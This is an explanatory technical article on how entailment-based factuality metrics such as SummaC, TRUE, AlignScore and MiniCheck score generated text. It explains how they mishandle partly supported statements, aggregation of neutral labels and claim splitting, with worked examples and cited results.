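# Failure modes of entailment-based factuality metrics: partial support, redundant reference content and bullet-point outputs

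## How an entailment-based metric arrives at a score

Language models sometimes make claims, called hallucinations, that have no basis in the document they are summarising or the passages they are citing. A person can find these by checking the text against its source, but that takes time and money, so developers rely on factuality metrics, which are programs that score how well a source supports a generated text. One large family, the entailment-based metrics, uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. These metrics cost little to run and work tolerably well on ordinary prose. However, because of how they work, they misjudge statements that the source supports only in part, source material that repeats itself, and bullet-point lists whose items are not full sentences.

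### Premise, hypothesis and label

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise that is assumed to be true and a hypothesis that is tested against it. The model labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, "contradiction" if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true, and "neutral" if the premise doesn't determine whether the hypothesis is true.

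The labels are easiest to understand from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave the crowdworkers who wrote the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as the definitely true caption. A caption about puppies running to catch a stick is neutral, because the dogs might be puppies chasing a stick. A caption about pets sitting on a couch is a contradiction, because the dogs are running. The corpus has about 570,000 of these short pairs, averaging 14.1 words in the premise and 8.3 in the hypothesis.

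Captions cover a narrow range of English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore collected another 433,000 pairs, known as MultiNLI or MNLI, from ten genres, including government reports, telephone calls and fiction. The premises average 22.3 words, and the team removed some kinds of writing from them by hand, including formulae, bibliographic references and lists. A parser recognised 98% of the hypotheses as complete sentences. The figure was still 89% for SNLI, where workers could also write bare noun phrases.

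One widely reused NLI model comes from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of factuality metrics. The model's public release was trained on six datasets, according to *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These include SNLI, MNLI, *FEVER* (2018), which is used for checking claims against textual sources, and *SCITAIL* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark), which contains science-exam pairs assembled from existing sentences. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports the average lengths below, in tokens (words or pieces of words), for four of the six.

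| Dataset | Premise | Hypothesis | Premise / hypothesis length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | photo caption | caption by a crowdworker | 16.9 / 9.5 |
| MNLI | sentence from one of ten genres | sentence by a crowdworker | 27.6 / 13.2 |
| FEVER | evidence from Wikipedia | claim by an annotator | 48.0 / 12.5 |
| VitaminC | Wikipedia sentence from before or after a factual revision | fact that one version supports and the other refutes, or that is neutral | 43.0 / 18.2 |
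| SciTail | sentence from the web | exam question and answer merged into a statement | – |
| PAWS | sentence from Wikipedia or the question site Quora | near-copy with words swapped, or a back-translation | – |

The datasets do not share a set of labels. SciTail labels its 27,026 pairs only "entails" or "neutral", according to its Hugging Face page. PAWS labels whether two sentences are paraphrases, which differs from entailment because a source can support a sentence that repeats only part of it. Honovich and colleagues point this out but accept the dataset because, they say, its non-paraphrases usually contradict each other.

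The entailment datasets all contain short texts, but a factuality metric often has to process much longer ones. Schuster and colleagues found that sources in a set of summarisation tests averaged 679 tokens, about 25 times the length of the average MNLI premise. Their own model could handle premises longer than its training examples, but its performance declined beyond about 400 tokens. Honovich and colleagues found that the performance of their best metrics declined from about 200 tokens.

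### From two texts to one number

To follow a metric through its steps, suppose the source reads, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932. It carries two railway lines." A language model, asked about the bridge, writes, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway lines and a footpath."

The metric first splits the output into statements. Most designs split at sentence boundaries. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) do this in ALCE, their benchmark for answers that cite passages. The Alder Bridge output is one sentence, so it counts as one statement even though it makes three claims. Sentence splitting is also not always reliable. In *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) replaced an earlier metric's splitter because it failed on badly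 punctuated text.

Next the metric needs a premise for each statement, which can be the whole source, one sentence of it, or something in between. For an answer with citations, Gao and colleagues join the passages that a statement cites and use them as the premise. Sometimes the premise is a reference answer, usually written by people. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) takes the reference as premise and the model's answer as hypothesis. Gao and colleagues also use the same classifier in the opposite direction, with the generated answer as premise and small claims from the reference answer as hypotheses, to measure how much of the expected content the output covers.

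Then comes the verdict. The classifier spreads its confidence over the labels, and the metric normally keeps only the figure for entailment. Many checkers merge neutral and contradiction into a single "unsupported" label, so that a source that is silent about a claim and one that denies it lead to the same result. With the two-sentence source above as premise, strict entailment requires these verdicts:

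| Hypothesis | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1932. | entailment | supported |
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1941. | contradiction | unsupported |
| The Alder Bridge carries a footpath. | neutral | unsupported |
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway lines and a footpath. | neutral | unsupported |

The last row is the output itself. Two of its three claims follow from the source, but a conjunction follows only if every part of it does, and the source doesn't mention a footpath. The source doesn't rule one out either, so the label is neutral rather than contradiction.

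Aggregation turns the verdicts into one score. Suppose the output has statements $S_1, \dots, S_N$, the source has pieces $D_1, \dots, D_M$, and $p_e(D_j, S_i)$ is the classifier's entailment score with piece $D_j$ as premise and statement $S_i$ as hypothesis. A common rule takes the best-matching piece for each statement and averages over the statements:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1 \le j \le M}\; p_e(D_j, S_i)$$

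*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four source sentences and three summary sentences, which make twelve pairs. The best scores for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.67. Nothing in the source supports the sentence that scored 0.04. When the same classifier received the whole document and the whole summary at once, it returned 0.91, which hid the unsupported sentence.

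Other designs fit the same formula with different settings. If $M = N = 1$, the metric compares one whole text with another. ALCE uses one premise per statement and restricts $p_e$ to 0 or 1, so its average is the share of statements that their citations support. Some metrics take the minimum over statements instead of the mean.

A yes-or-no verdict requires a threshold, which can be applied at two points. Laban and colleagues apply it at the end, to the score of the whole summary, and choose its value separately for each dataset on held-out examples. A checker that judges sentence by sentence applies it earlier, to each $p_e$, typically at 0.5. In the worked case, the entire summary passes if a cut-off of 0.5 is applied to the final score of 0.67, but the third statement fails if the same cut-off is applied to each statement. The 0.67 should not be read as a probability. Both Schuster and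 colleagues and Glover and colleagues warn that NLI scores are not calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often the model is right.

### Support, truth and two kinds of error

Even if the Alder Bridge really has a footpath, the verdict stays the same, because the source does not mention one. Honovich and colleagues adopt this strict reading on purpose, because whether a statement is true of the world depends partly on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, while whether a given text supports it is a narrower and better-defined question. Laban and colleagues call a summary that adds correct background knowledge "accurate but inconsistent". Conversely, if the source wrongly gives the year as 1932, an output that repeats the error passes. "Factuality" in the name of these metrics therefore means faithfulness to a source, and a high score is evidence of truth only to the extent that the source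 is accurate.

The metric can also misjudge whether text is supported. A false positive is unsupported text that the metric passes, such as the sentence with the footpath, and a false negative is supported text that it fails, such as a bare "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932". Some papers use these terms the other way round. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a checker of the same name, uses "false positive" in its introduction for a correct statement that triggers an alarm.

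Most comparisons of checkers weigh the two errors equally by means of balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of supported texts that the metric passes and the share of unsupported texts that it fails. With $TP$, $TN$, $FP$ and $FN$ for the counts of true and false positives and negatives,

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of faithful summaries in their six test sets ranged from under 7% to over 90%. On the test set with the highest share, a metric that passed every summary would have a plain accuracy of over 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

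### Four designs and their present use

The first attempts to reuse NLI models for this purpose went badly. Laban and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which ranking summaries by NLI score could increase the number of errors, and a 2020 one in which an off-the-shelf model reached 52% accuracy on a yes-or-no task. They blamed the use of models trained on sentence-length text to score whole documents, so their method, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences. The simple version of SummaC is the formula above. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that converts a 50-bin histogram of all of a statement's scores into one number, so that a single outlier counts for less. Balanced accuracy on their benchmark was 72.1% for the simple version, 74.4% for SummaC-Conv and 61.3% for an NLI model applied to whole documents.

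Glover and colleagues could not reproduce the 72.1% figure. They got 75.1% when they used the entailment score alone, as the SummaC paper describes, and 69.0% when they subtracted the contradiction score, as the released code does by default. They attribute the discrepancy to thresholds tuned on the test data, which the SummaC team confirmed to them. Subtracting the contradiction score changed the result by about six points, which is a reason not to read much into small gaps between metrics of this kind.

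Honovich and colleagues fine-tuned a large model, T5-11B (11 billion parameters), on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset built around pairs that earlier models got wrong. They gave it the full source and the full output at once. Over the nine datasets that allowed a fair comparison, it did about as well as the simple SummaC (81.5 against 81.4 on a measure of ranking quality where 50 is chance). The model that others downloaded is also called TRUE, but it was trained on the six datasets in the table instead of ANLI, and it outputs only 1 or 0.

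AlignScore, from 2023, has only 355 million parameters but was trained on 4.7 million examples. Like SummaC, it divides the source into segments. *MiniCheck* treats it as the best specialised checker up to that point and changes the training data, using only 35,000 examples. About 21,000 of them come from ANLI. The rest are synthetic and target claims that contain several facts. For each small fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, and then a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving out one sentence gave a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. A second method started from real documents and deleted their sentences one at a time. The resulting checker judges each output sentence separately against each document, and passes the sentence if its score against any one document is above 0.5.

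On a benchmark that pools ten datasets, the largest MiniCheck model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 61.0% for the released TRUE model, which is more than ten times the size of the MiniCheck model. GPT-4, prompted to do the same task, scored 75.3% but cost over 400 times as much.

All four metrics are still in use. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, treat MiniCheck as the state of the art for its size. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, train summarisers with SummaC-Conv as one of two guiding scores and evaluate the results with AlignScore, so errors in these metrics can affect how a model is trained or inflate its results. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, from October 2026, still uses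 the six-dataset TRUE model as its entailment baseline, although it does not present the model as the best available.

These checkers differ in size and training but follow the same steps, and each of the three failures affects a different step. Partial support affects the verdict, where one label must cover a sentence that is right about the date and the railway lines but unsupported on the footpath. Aggregation then determines how much the error lowers the score. Redundant content affects the choice of premise, because several pieces of source may say the same thing or each contain half of the evidence. It also disrupts citation precision, which tests whether every cited passage contributes to the support. Fragments affect the first step, when the metric splits the output. A bullet that reads only "a footpath" makes no claim until the bridge and the verb are restored, and the classifier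 that receives it was trained almost entirely on whole sentences.

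## What the classifier does with a partly supported statement

Partly supported statements, like the sentence about the Alder Bridge and its footpath, are common. People checked 12,681 citations from AI search engines and found that 11% supported only part of the statement that cited them. An NLI classifier has no label for partial support, and its entailment score doesn't measure how much of a statement the source supports.

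### Three grades of support and three labels

People who check citations by hand often grade them as full support, partial support or no support. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) takes its definitions of these grades from a 2023 study of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang. A citation gives full support if it supports every detail of the statement, and partial support if it supports some details while others are unsupported or contradicted. It gives no support if it supports nothing in the statement, either because it is irrelevant or because it contradicts the statement.

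These grades describe how much of the statement the source bears out, whereas an NLI label applies to the statement as a whole. With the same two-sentence source as before ("The Alder Bridge opened in 1932. It carries two railway lines."), the two scales come apart:

| Statement | Grade of support | NLI label |
|---|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway lines. | full | entailment |
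| The Alder Bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway lines and a footpath. | partial | neutral |
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1941 and carries two railway lines. | partial | contradiction |
| The Alder Bridge is green. | none | neutral |
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1941. | none | contradiction |

A partly supported statement can be neutral or a contradiction, depending on whether the source omits the unsupported detail or contradicts it. Either way, it gets the same label as some statements with no support at all. A checker with only two labels labels the last four rows "unsupported".

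An entailment classifier may give partial overlap and irrelevance the same label. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) sorts pairs of claims from biographies in different languages into six relations, including partial overlap. One baseline ran a three-label NLI model on each pair in both directions and counted the pair as an exact match if each claim entailed the other. It couldn't separate partial overlap from irrelevance, because the model could label both as neutral. A MiniCheck model couldn't separate them either, because it labeled partial overlap, irrelevance and contradiction all as "unsupported".

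*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato, 2023) describes neutral as a catch-all label with at least two meanings. An annotator may find no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, or strong reasons for both. Neither meaning is equivalent to partial support, and the paper argues against treating neutral as the halfway point between the other two labels. Annotators also agree least on neutral.

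The above describes a correct classifier. A real one may not return neutral when the source and the statement have a lot in common. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied "not enough information", the label that fact-checking datasets use in place of neutral. They trained the same model several times, changing only the evidence that accompanied the "not enough information" examples, and tested each version on 54 scientific claims paired with on-topic but insufficient evidence. The version trained on unrelated passages labeled 21.6% of the claims correctly and called 57.4% supported. The version trained on a fixed "no evidence" marker got none right. Training on passages that shared many words with the claim but didn't settle it raised the share labeled correctly to 69.1%, and training on a balanced mixture of all the evidence types raised it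 to 91.5%.

Only some of those 54 cases involve partial support, too few to analyse separately. The crowdworkers who wrote the neutral sentences in SNLI and MNLI could also see the premise, so training on those datasets does at least include neutral pairs that share a topic. We therefore can't estimate from the study how often a factuality metric passes a partly supported sentence. The study does show that a classifier can treat overlap as support, and the footpath sentence overlaps heavily with its source.

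### Why the entailment score is not a degree of support

Suppose that a statement makes $k$ claims, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the source entails claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. One natural measure of the degree of support is the share of claims that the source entails. Entailment of the whole statement is the product:

$$\text{degree of support} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i \qquad\qquad \text{entailment} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

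For the footpath sentence, the degree of support is $(1+1+0)/3 \approx 0.67$, while the product is $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$. The classifier's score $p_e$ estimates the probability that the product equals 1. A perfect classifier would therefore give the footpath sentence a score of 0, even though two thirds of it is supported.

A score of 0.67 would indicate uncertainty about which label applies. A fully supported sentence could get the same score as a partly supported one just because its wording is unusual, as in "A pair of railway lines runs over the Alder Bridge, whose opening took place in 1932."

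An entailment probability measures the classifier's confidence in its label, which is easy to confuse with how much of the statement is supported. For example, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, keep the probabilities as well as the labels because they take entailment scores of 0.95 and 0.60 to represent "very different amounts of support".

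A third quantity is how likely the statement is to be true given the source. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to estimate this with a slider for 61,597 pairs from SNLI. Pairs with the same label received very different estimates. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", estimates averaged 95% for the neutral hypothesis "A man performs a song" and 0.6% for another neutral hypothesis, "A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium". The premise supports part of the stadium sentence, that a man is singing, but the sentence as a whole is unlikely because each extra detail is another thing that could be false. Even a model that predicted these estimates perfectly would therefore not be measuring partial support.

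Models that learn from labels alone don't predict the estimates well either. When the team converted SNLI's labels to numbers and trained a model on roughly 500,000 pairs, its predictions clustered around three values, one for each label, and had a correlation of 0.50 with people's estimates. Training on 55,517 pairs with slider estimates gave a correlation of 0.63.

### What happens as more of a text becomes unsupported

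Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, varied how much of a text was unsupported. They took 51 five-sentence summaries of customer-support conversations from the travel industry and replaced between one and five of the sentences with faulty versions. GPT-4o wrote two faulty versions of each sentence. One changed a fact, so that a charge of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars became 899.50. The other kept the original sentence and added something that wasn't in the source, such as that the charge was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14. Like the footpath sentence, a sentence with an addition combines correct original content with a new, unsupported detail.

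The main NLI-based checker in the experiment was HHEM, a small open-source classifier from the company Vectara. The team rescaled its scores from the usual 0–1 range to 1–5, where 5 means fully faithful, and also fine-tuned two versions of it on synthetic errors. The average scores were:

| Checker | No faulty sentences | A changed fact in all five | An added fact in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 4.25 | 1.55 | 3.27 |
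| HHEM, fine-tuned on changed facts | 3.83 | 1.10 | 1.96 |
| HHEM, fine-tuned on added facts | 4.16 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4 with a grading rubric | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

Under strict entailment, a single unsupported addition should give the whole text the lowest score. HHEM's average score was still 3.27 when every sentence contained such an addition. If the rescaling was linear, that is about 0.57 on the original scale, above the usual cut-off of 0.5.

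HHEM's score for a partly supported text seems to depend on which errors its training data contained. The model gave these texts an average of 3.27 before fine-tuning and 1.08, which is close to the strict answer, after fine-tuning on added facts. This change makes it hard to believe that HHEM measures degree of support, although 3.27 alone could be seen as a sensible score for texts that are partly right. The 3.27 average could also come from a mixture of very high and very low scores, in which case no individual score would reflect a degree of support.

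Fine-tuning on added facts is a possible fix, but it was easy to overdo. With 400 good and 400 faulty examples, five passes over the data made the model too strict, so the team reduced the number of passes to three. All the texts came from one industry and the errors were synthetic, so the exact figures may not apply to other material.

### Citations that people graded by hand

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues uses real errors from AI search engines such as Bing Chat. Human assessors graded 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from these engines, marking 6,616 as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none. Many of the cited web pages were thousands of words long, so the team split them into chunks of at most 150 words and used the assessors' evidence sentences to find the supporting chunks.

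They compared three kinds of metric. The entailment-based ones included SummaC, AlignScore and the released TRUE model, which they call AutoAIS. Because AutoAIS outputs only 1 or 0, they used the probability it assigned to "1" as its score. The two similarity metrics were BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in the two texts, and BARTScore, which measures how probable the statement is as a continuation of the cited text. They also prompted GPT-3.5 to grade the citations.

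One test measured how well each metric separated two grades at a time. The figures below are the percent chance that a pair with the higher grade also gets the higher score, where guessing would give 50.

| Metric | Full against none | Full against partial | Partial against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 92.61 | 82.31 | 73.90 |
| AlignScore | 90.79 | 81.41 | 69.78 |
| SummaC-Conv | 85.01 | 78.74 | 61.84 |
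| SummaC, simple version | 78.60 | 72.96 | 58.67 |
| BERTScore | 91.55 | 75.94 | 78.72 |
| BARTScore | 87.43 | 75.42 | 71.34 |
| GPT-3.5, three grades | 57.84 | 52.79 | 55.48 |

AutoAIS gives some partly supported statements scores as high as fully supported ones, and others scores as low as unsupported ones. This fits neither strict entailment nor a true measure of degree. A perfect judge of strict entailment would separate full from partial support almost every time, but would do only about as well as chance between partial and none, since neither is entailed. A true measure of degree would separate all three levels well. BERTScore is better than AutoAIS at telling partial support from none, probably because a citation that supports half a statement tends to share more of its content than an irrelevant one does. But similarity is a poorer guide to whether the other half is supported, and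 BERTScore is worse than AutoAIS at telling full support from partial.

AutoAIS sometimes scores partly supported statements too low and unsupported statements too high. It gave a score of 0.0004 to the statement "Love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership", which the assessors had graded as partly supported. That score is defensible as an NLI judgment, because the citation doesn't establish the whole statement, but it is wrong as a measure of support. In another case, a citation about carpal tunnel syndrome resembled the statement but didn't mention the treatments that the statement listed. The assessors graded it as no support, and AutoAIS gave it an intermediate score.

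The metrics ranked differently on the other two tests. AutoAIS correlated best with the human grades, at 0.638, followed by BARTScore at 0.598. But the similarity metrics did better at ranking chunks of text from most to least supportive. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the same work, reports ranking scores over the top five chunks of 0.878 for BARTScore, 0.865 for BERTScore and 0.846 for AutoAIS, where 1 is perfect. The suggested reason is that entailment metrics are more easily misled by irrelevant text.

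GPT-3.5 performed close to chance, but it is an old model, so its result is weak evidence about current language-model judges. The entailment metrics in the table, however, are the same ones developers still use.

### What merging the grades does to a score

The classifiers have no label for partial support, so researchers who test them often remove that label from the human annotations too. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, collected three judgements for each of about 4,000 sentences from long answers. Annotators marked each sentence as supported, partially supported or not supported by a set of documents, and highlighted the unsupported words in the partial cases. By majority vote, 59% of the sentences were supported, 6% partially supported and 35% not supported. The team then merged "partially supported" with "not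 supported" to evaluate NLI models.

The merge agrees with strict entailment, and it suits a reader who wants to know which sentences to trust in full. It also discards information that the annotators had already provided, including the highlighted words. The effect differs from one system to another:

| System, with the same documents | Supported | Partial | Not supported | "Unsupported" after merging |
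|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 95% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| Alpaca | 61% | 7% | 32% | 39% |

For WebGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to answer questions from web pages, two fifths of the sentences labelled "unsupported" are partly supported. For Alpaca, a small open model, the share is under a fifth. The released TRUE model was over 80% accurate on these labels, which merge partly supported sentences with unsupported ones, but that figure doesn't show whether its mistakes fell mainly on the partly supported sentences.

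Where partial support is more common, the decision to merge can determine most of the score. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether language models can back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes. According to a language-model judge, the quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of cited claims, depending on the model, but for most models they at least partly supported the vast majority. A model that ranks near the bottom on full support could score almost perfectly if partial support counted as a pass.

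### Source sentences that each support part of a claim

Partial support can also arise when the statement is entirely correct. Suppose the metric compares the claim "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway lines" with one source sentence at a time, and the source gives the opening date in one sentence and the number of railway lines in another. Neither sentence entails the whole claim, so the correct label is neutral both times, which is also the correct label for an unrelated sentence.

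Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, a study of how to rank source sentences so that someone checking a claim can stop reading as early as possible. Each ranking scores 1 if the reader reaches sufficient evidence with no wasted sentences, 0.5 if they read one more than necessary, 0.33 for two more, and so on. Over 1,000 claims from three datasets, a fine-tuned NLI model averaged 0.31, while a simple comparison of sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) averaged 0.47.

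Most of the gap comes from claims that need more than one sentence of evidence:

| Sentences needed | Fine-tuned NLI | Embedding similarity | GPT-4o, picking one sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Alt and colleagues hypothesise that NLI models often don't score partly supporting sentences far enough above neutral ones, so useful evidence is ranked among irrelevant sentences. The way the labels work would lead one to expect this, but the ranking results don't prove it, because their NLI method also has to choose whether to rank sentences by entailment or by contradiction. It might choose wrongly more often when no single sentence settles the claim. Comparing the raw scores of partly supporting and irrelevant sentences would test the hypothesis more directly.

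### How a 97% neutral reading became "Support"

Sometimes the classifier correctly returns neutral, but the next step of the metric discards that result. For example, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested an NLI model on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, including 1,025 whose correct label was "Not Enough Evidence". The metric labelled 447 of these 1,025 claims "Support" and 531 "Contradict", a total of 978.

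For each claim, the system retrieved the five most relevant source sentences and ran the classifier on each one separately. It then weighted the entailment and contradiction probabilities by each sentence's relevance $R_i$, added them up, and compared the two totals:

$$P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{ent}}}{\sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{ent}} + \sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{con}}}, \qquad P_{\text{con}} = 1 - P_{\text{ent}}$$

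The verdict was "Support" if $P_{\text{ent}}$ was at least 0.52 and "Contradict" if $P_{\text{con}}$ was at least 0.52. The formula doesn't use the neutral probability.

In one case, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, about 1.65% was entailment and about 1.35% was contradiction. The formula leaves out the neutral share, so the score was 1.65 divided by 3, or 0.55 (the exact value was 0.551). This is above 0.52, so the system answered "Support", even though the classifier's output showed almost no evidence either way and entailment exceeded contradiction by less than half a percentage point.

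Since the two shares always add up to 1, the system could answer "Not Enough Evidence" only when $P_{\text{ent}}$ was between 0.48 and 0.52. Only 47 of the 1,025 claims fell in that range. The classifier's own outputs were often much better than the system's answers. In 61.5% of the 978 errors, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral.

The team deliberately left out the neutral score because, if one sentence strongly supports a claim and the other four are irrelevant, a simple average is mostly neutral and the good evidence disappears. Taking the highest entailment score among the five sentences would also solve this problem, while still requiring that score to pass a fixed threshold. The team tried this rule and rejected it because it scored 0.645 on their development set, against 0.724 for the formula above. However, that set contained only claims whose correct answer was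 "Support" or "Contradict". Every "Not Enough Evidence" verdict therefore counted as an error, so the comparison could not reveal the errors caused by almost never giving that verdict.

This is a design error in the aggregation, separate from partial support. Neutral is the correct label for a partly supported statement, but it doesn't show that some of the statement is right. Here neutral was correct and sufficient, but the formula left it out. The two problems can combine. If a classifier gave the footpath sentence 95% neutral, 3% entailment and 2% contradiction, the same formula would return 0.60 and the whole sentence would pass, including the footpath claim.

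### Labels that keep the distinction

A metric can fix the aggregation error by keeping the neutral class until the final verdict. It can do this by requiring the entailment score to pass its own threshold, not just exceed the contradiction score. Developers need to choose that threshold on data that includes claims with insufficient evidence.

Partial support requires a different kind of output, such as a graded label. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking what peer reviewers say about a manuscript, has separate labels for "Partially Supported" and "Not Determined", which keeps partly correct claims apart from claims the manuscript can't settle. Its example of partial support is a reviewer's claim that a method beats all baselines when the manuscript shows that it beats most of them. Strict NLI would label that claim a contradiction, although the reviewer is nearly right. *CoVer* (2026)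 labels a statement "Partially Supported" if some of its subclaims are supported and others are unsupported or refuted.

These definitions differ. *Peerify* counts an overstated result as partial support even if the sentence makes only one claim, whereas *CoVer* allows the grade only when there are at least two subclaims. Anyone who reports a partial grade therefore has to state which definition the metric uses and train its classifier on examples that match. Relabelling middling entailment scores as "partial" wouldn't work, because a middling score may only reflect the classifier's uncertainty.

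A grade also doesn't show where the fault is. An editor who saw "partially supported" beside the Alder Bridge sentence would know that something was wrong, but would still have to compare all three claims with the source. A localised verdict would identify the footpath claim as the unsupported one. Annotators for Chen, Xu and colleagues gave this kind of verdict by highlighting the unsupported words. Automatic metrics usually try to locate the fault by splitting the sentence into subclaims and judging each one separately.

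## Splitting statements and combining the verdicts

A metric that splits the Alder Bridge sentence gets three subclaims, each with its own verdict:

| Subclaim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1932. | 1 |
| The Alder Bridge carries two railway lines. | 1 |
| The Alder Bridge carries a footpath. | 0 |

The metric then combines the verdicts into a score. Taking the minimum gives 0, which matches the correct verdict on the whole sentence, because the source doesn't support everything in it. Splitting can still help, because the classifier gets simpler hypotheses and the user can see which subclaim failed. Taking the mean gives 2/3, the degree of support. Neither score reflects how much an error matters, so both would be the same if the sentence had invented a death toll instead of a footpath.

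*FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) scores a summary by averaging the scores of the claims extracted from it. Each claim's score is its entailment probability minus its contradiction probability, which should make a contradicted claim lower the average more than a claim that is absent from the source. However, the metric compares each claim with several passages of the source and keeps the highest score. An unrelated passage scores about 0, which is higher than the score of about −1 for a passage that contradicts the claim, so the metric often discards the contradiction.

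### What splitting can break

Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, define two measures of a good split. Soundness is the share of subclaims that follow from the original statement. For a statement $H$ with subclaims $h_1, \dots, h_n$,

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[H \text{ entails } h_i]$$

Completeness is 1 if the subclaims together cover everything in $H$, and 0 otherwise. When a split is fully sound and complete, the source entails the statement exactly when it entails every subclaim, so the minimum of the subclaim verdicts gives the right answer.

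An incomplete split can hide an error. If the splitter leaves out the subclaim about the footpath, the other two subclaims pass and so does the sentence. An unsound split can make a fully supported sentence fail, for example if the splitter adds "The Alder Bridge is still in use".

Many incomplete splits lose a qualification or a connection instead of a whole fact. "The bridge closed because of a flood" might become "The bridge closed" and "There was a flood". A source could support both but not the causal link between them. Some sentences shouldn't be split at all. For example, "The bridge opened in 1931 or 1932" entails neither "The bridge opened in 1931" nor "The bridge opened in 1932".

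In practice, splitters also produce nonsense. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) report that a language model split "The garbage man sweeps up where the can spilled" into parts that included "The thing being swept is up." A splitter can also leave too much together. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which a claim with several parts stayed whole and the checker accepted it on partial evidence.

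*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers for guaranteeing that splitting a statement preserves its truth. It adds that a split that preserves truth may still lose what the original sentence implied.

Even a perfect split leaves the errors of the classifier, and the minimum rule accumulates them. Suppose that the classifier passes each supported subclaim with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that a fully supported statement with $n$ subclaims passes is then

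$$P(\text{all pass}) = 0.95^{\,n}$$

This is 86% for three subclaims, 77% for five and 60% for ten. Independence is a simplification, because an unusual phrase in the source could cause several errors at once. Without that assumption, the figure for five subclaims could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. The expected value of the mean, by contrast, is 0.95 however many subclaims there are.

### Tests of splitting against whole sentences

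Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable results in *WiCE*, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences paired with the web pages they cite. They prompted GPT-3.5 to split each sentence into individual facts, or subclaims, and crowdworkers checked the splits of 700 sentences. The subclaims covered all the information in 92.3% of the sentences, and 97.7% of the subclaims faithfully presented part of the original. An error of either kind occurred in 8.6% of the sentences, and about a third of the errors were trivial, such as ignoring a parenthesis.

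Splitting reduced partial support but didn't eliminate it. In the development set, 54.7% of the sentences and 18.2% of the subclaims were partially supported. These shares are higher than in Wikipedia as a whole because the team had removed sentences that an NLI model easily confirmed. A metric that splits statements therefore still has to handle some partially supported hypotheses.

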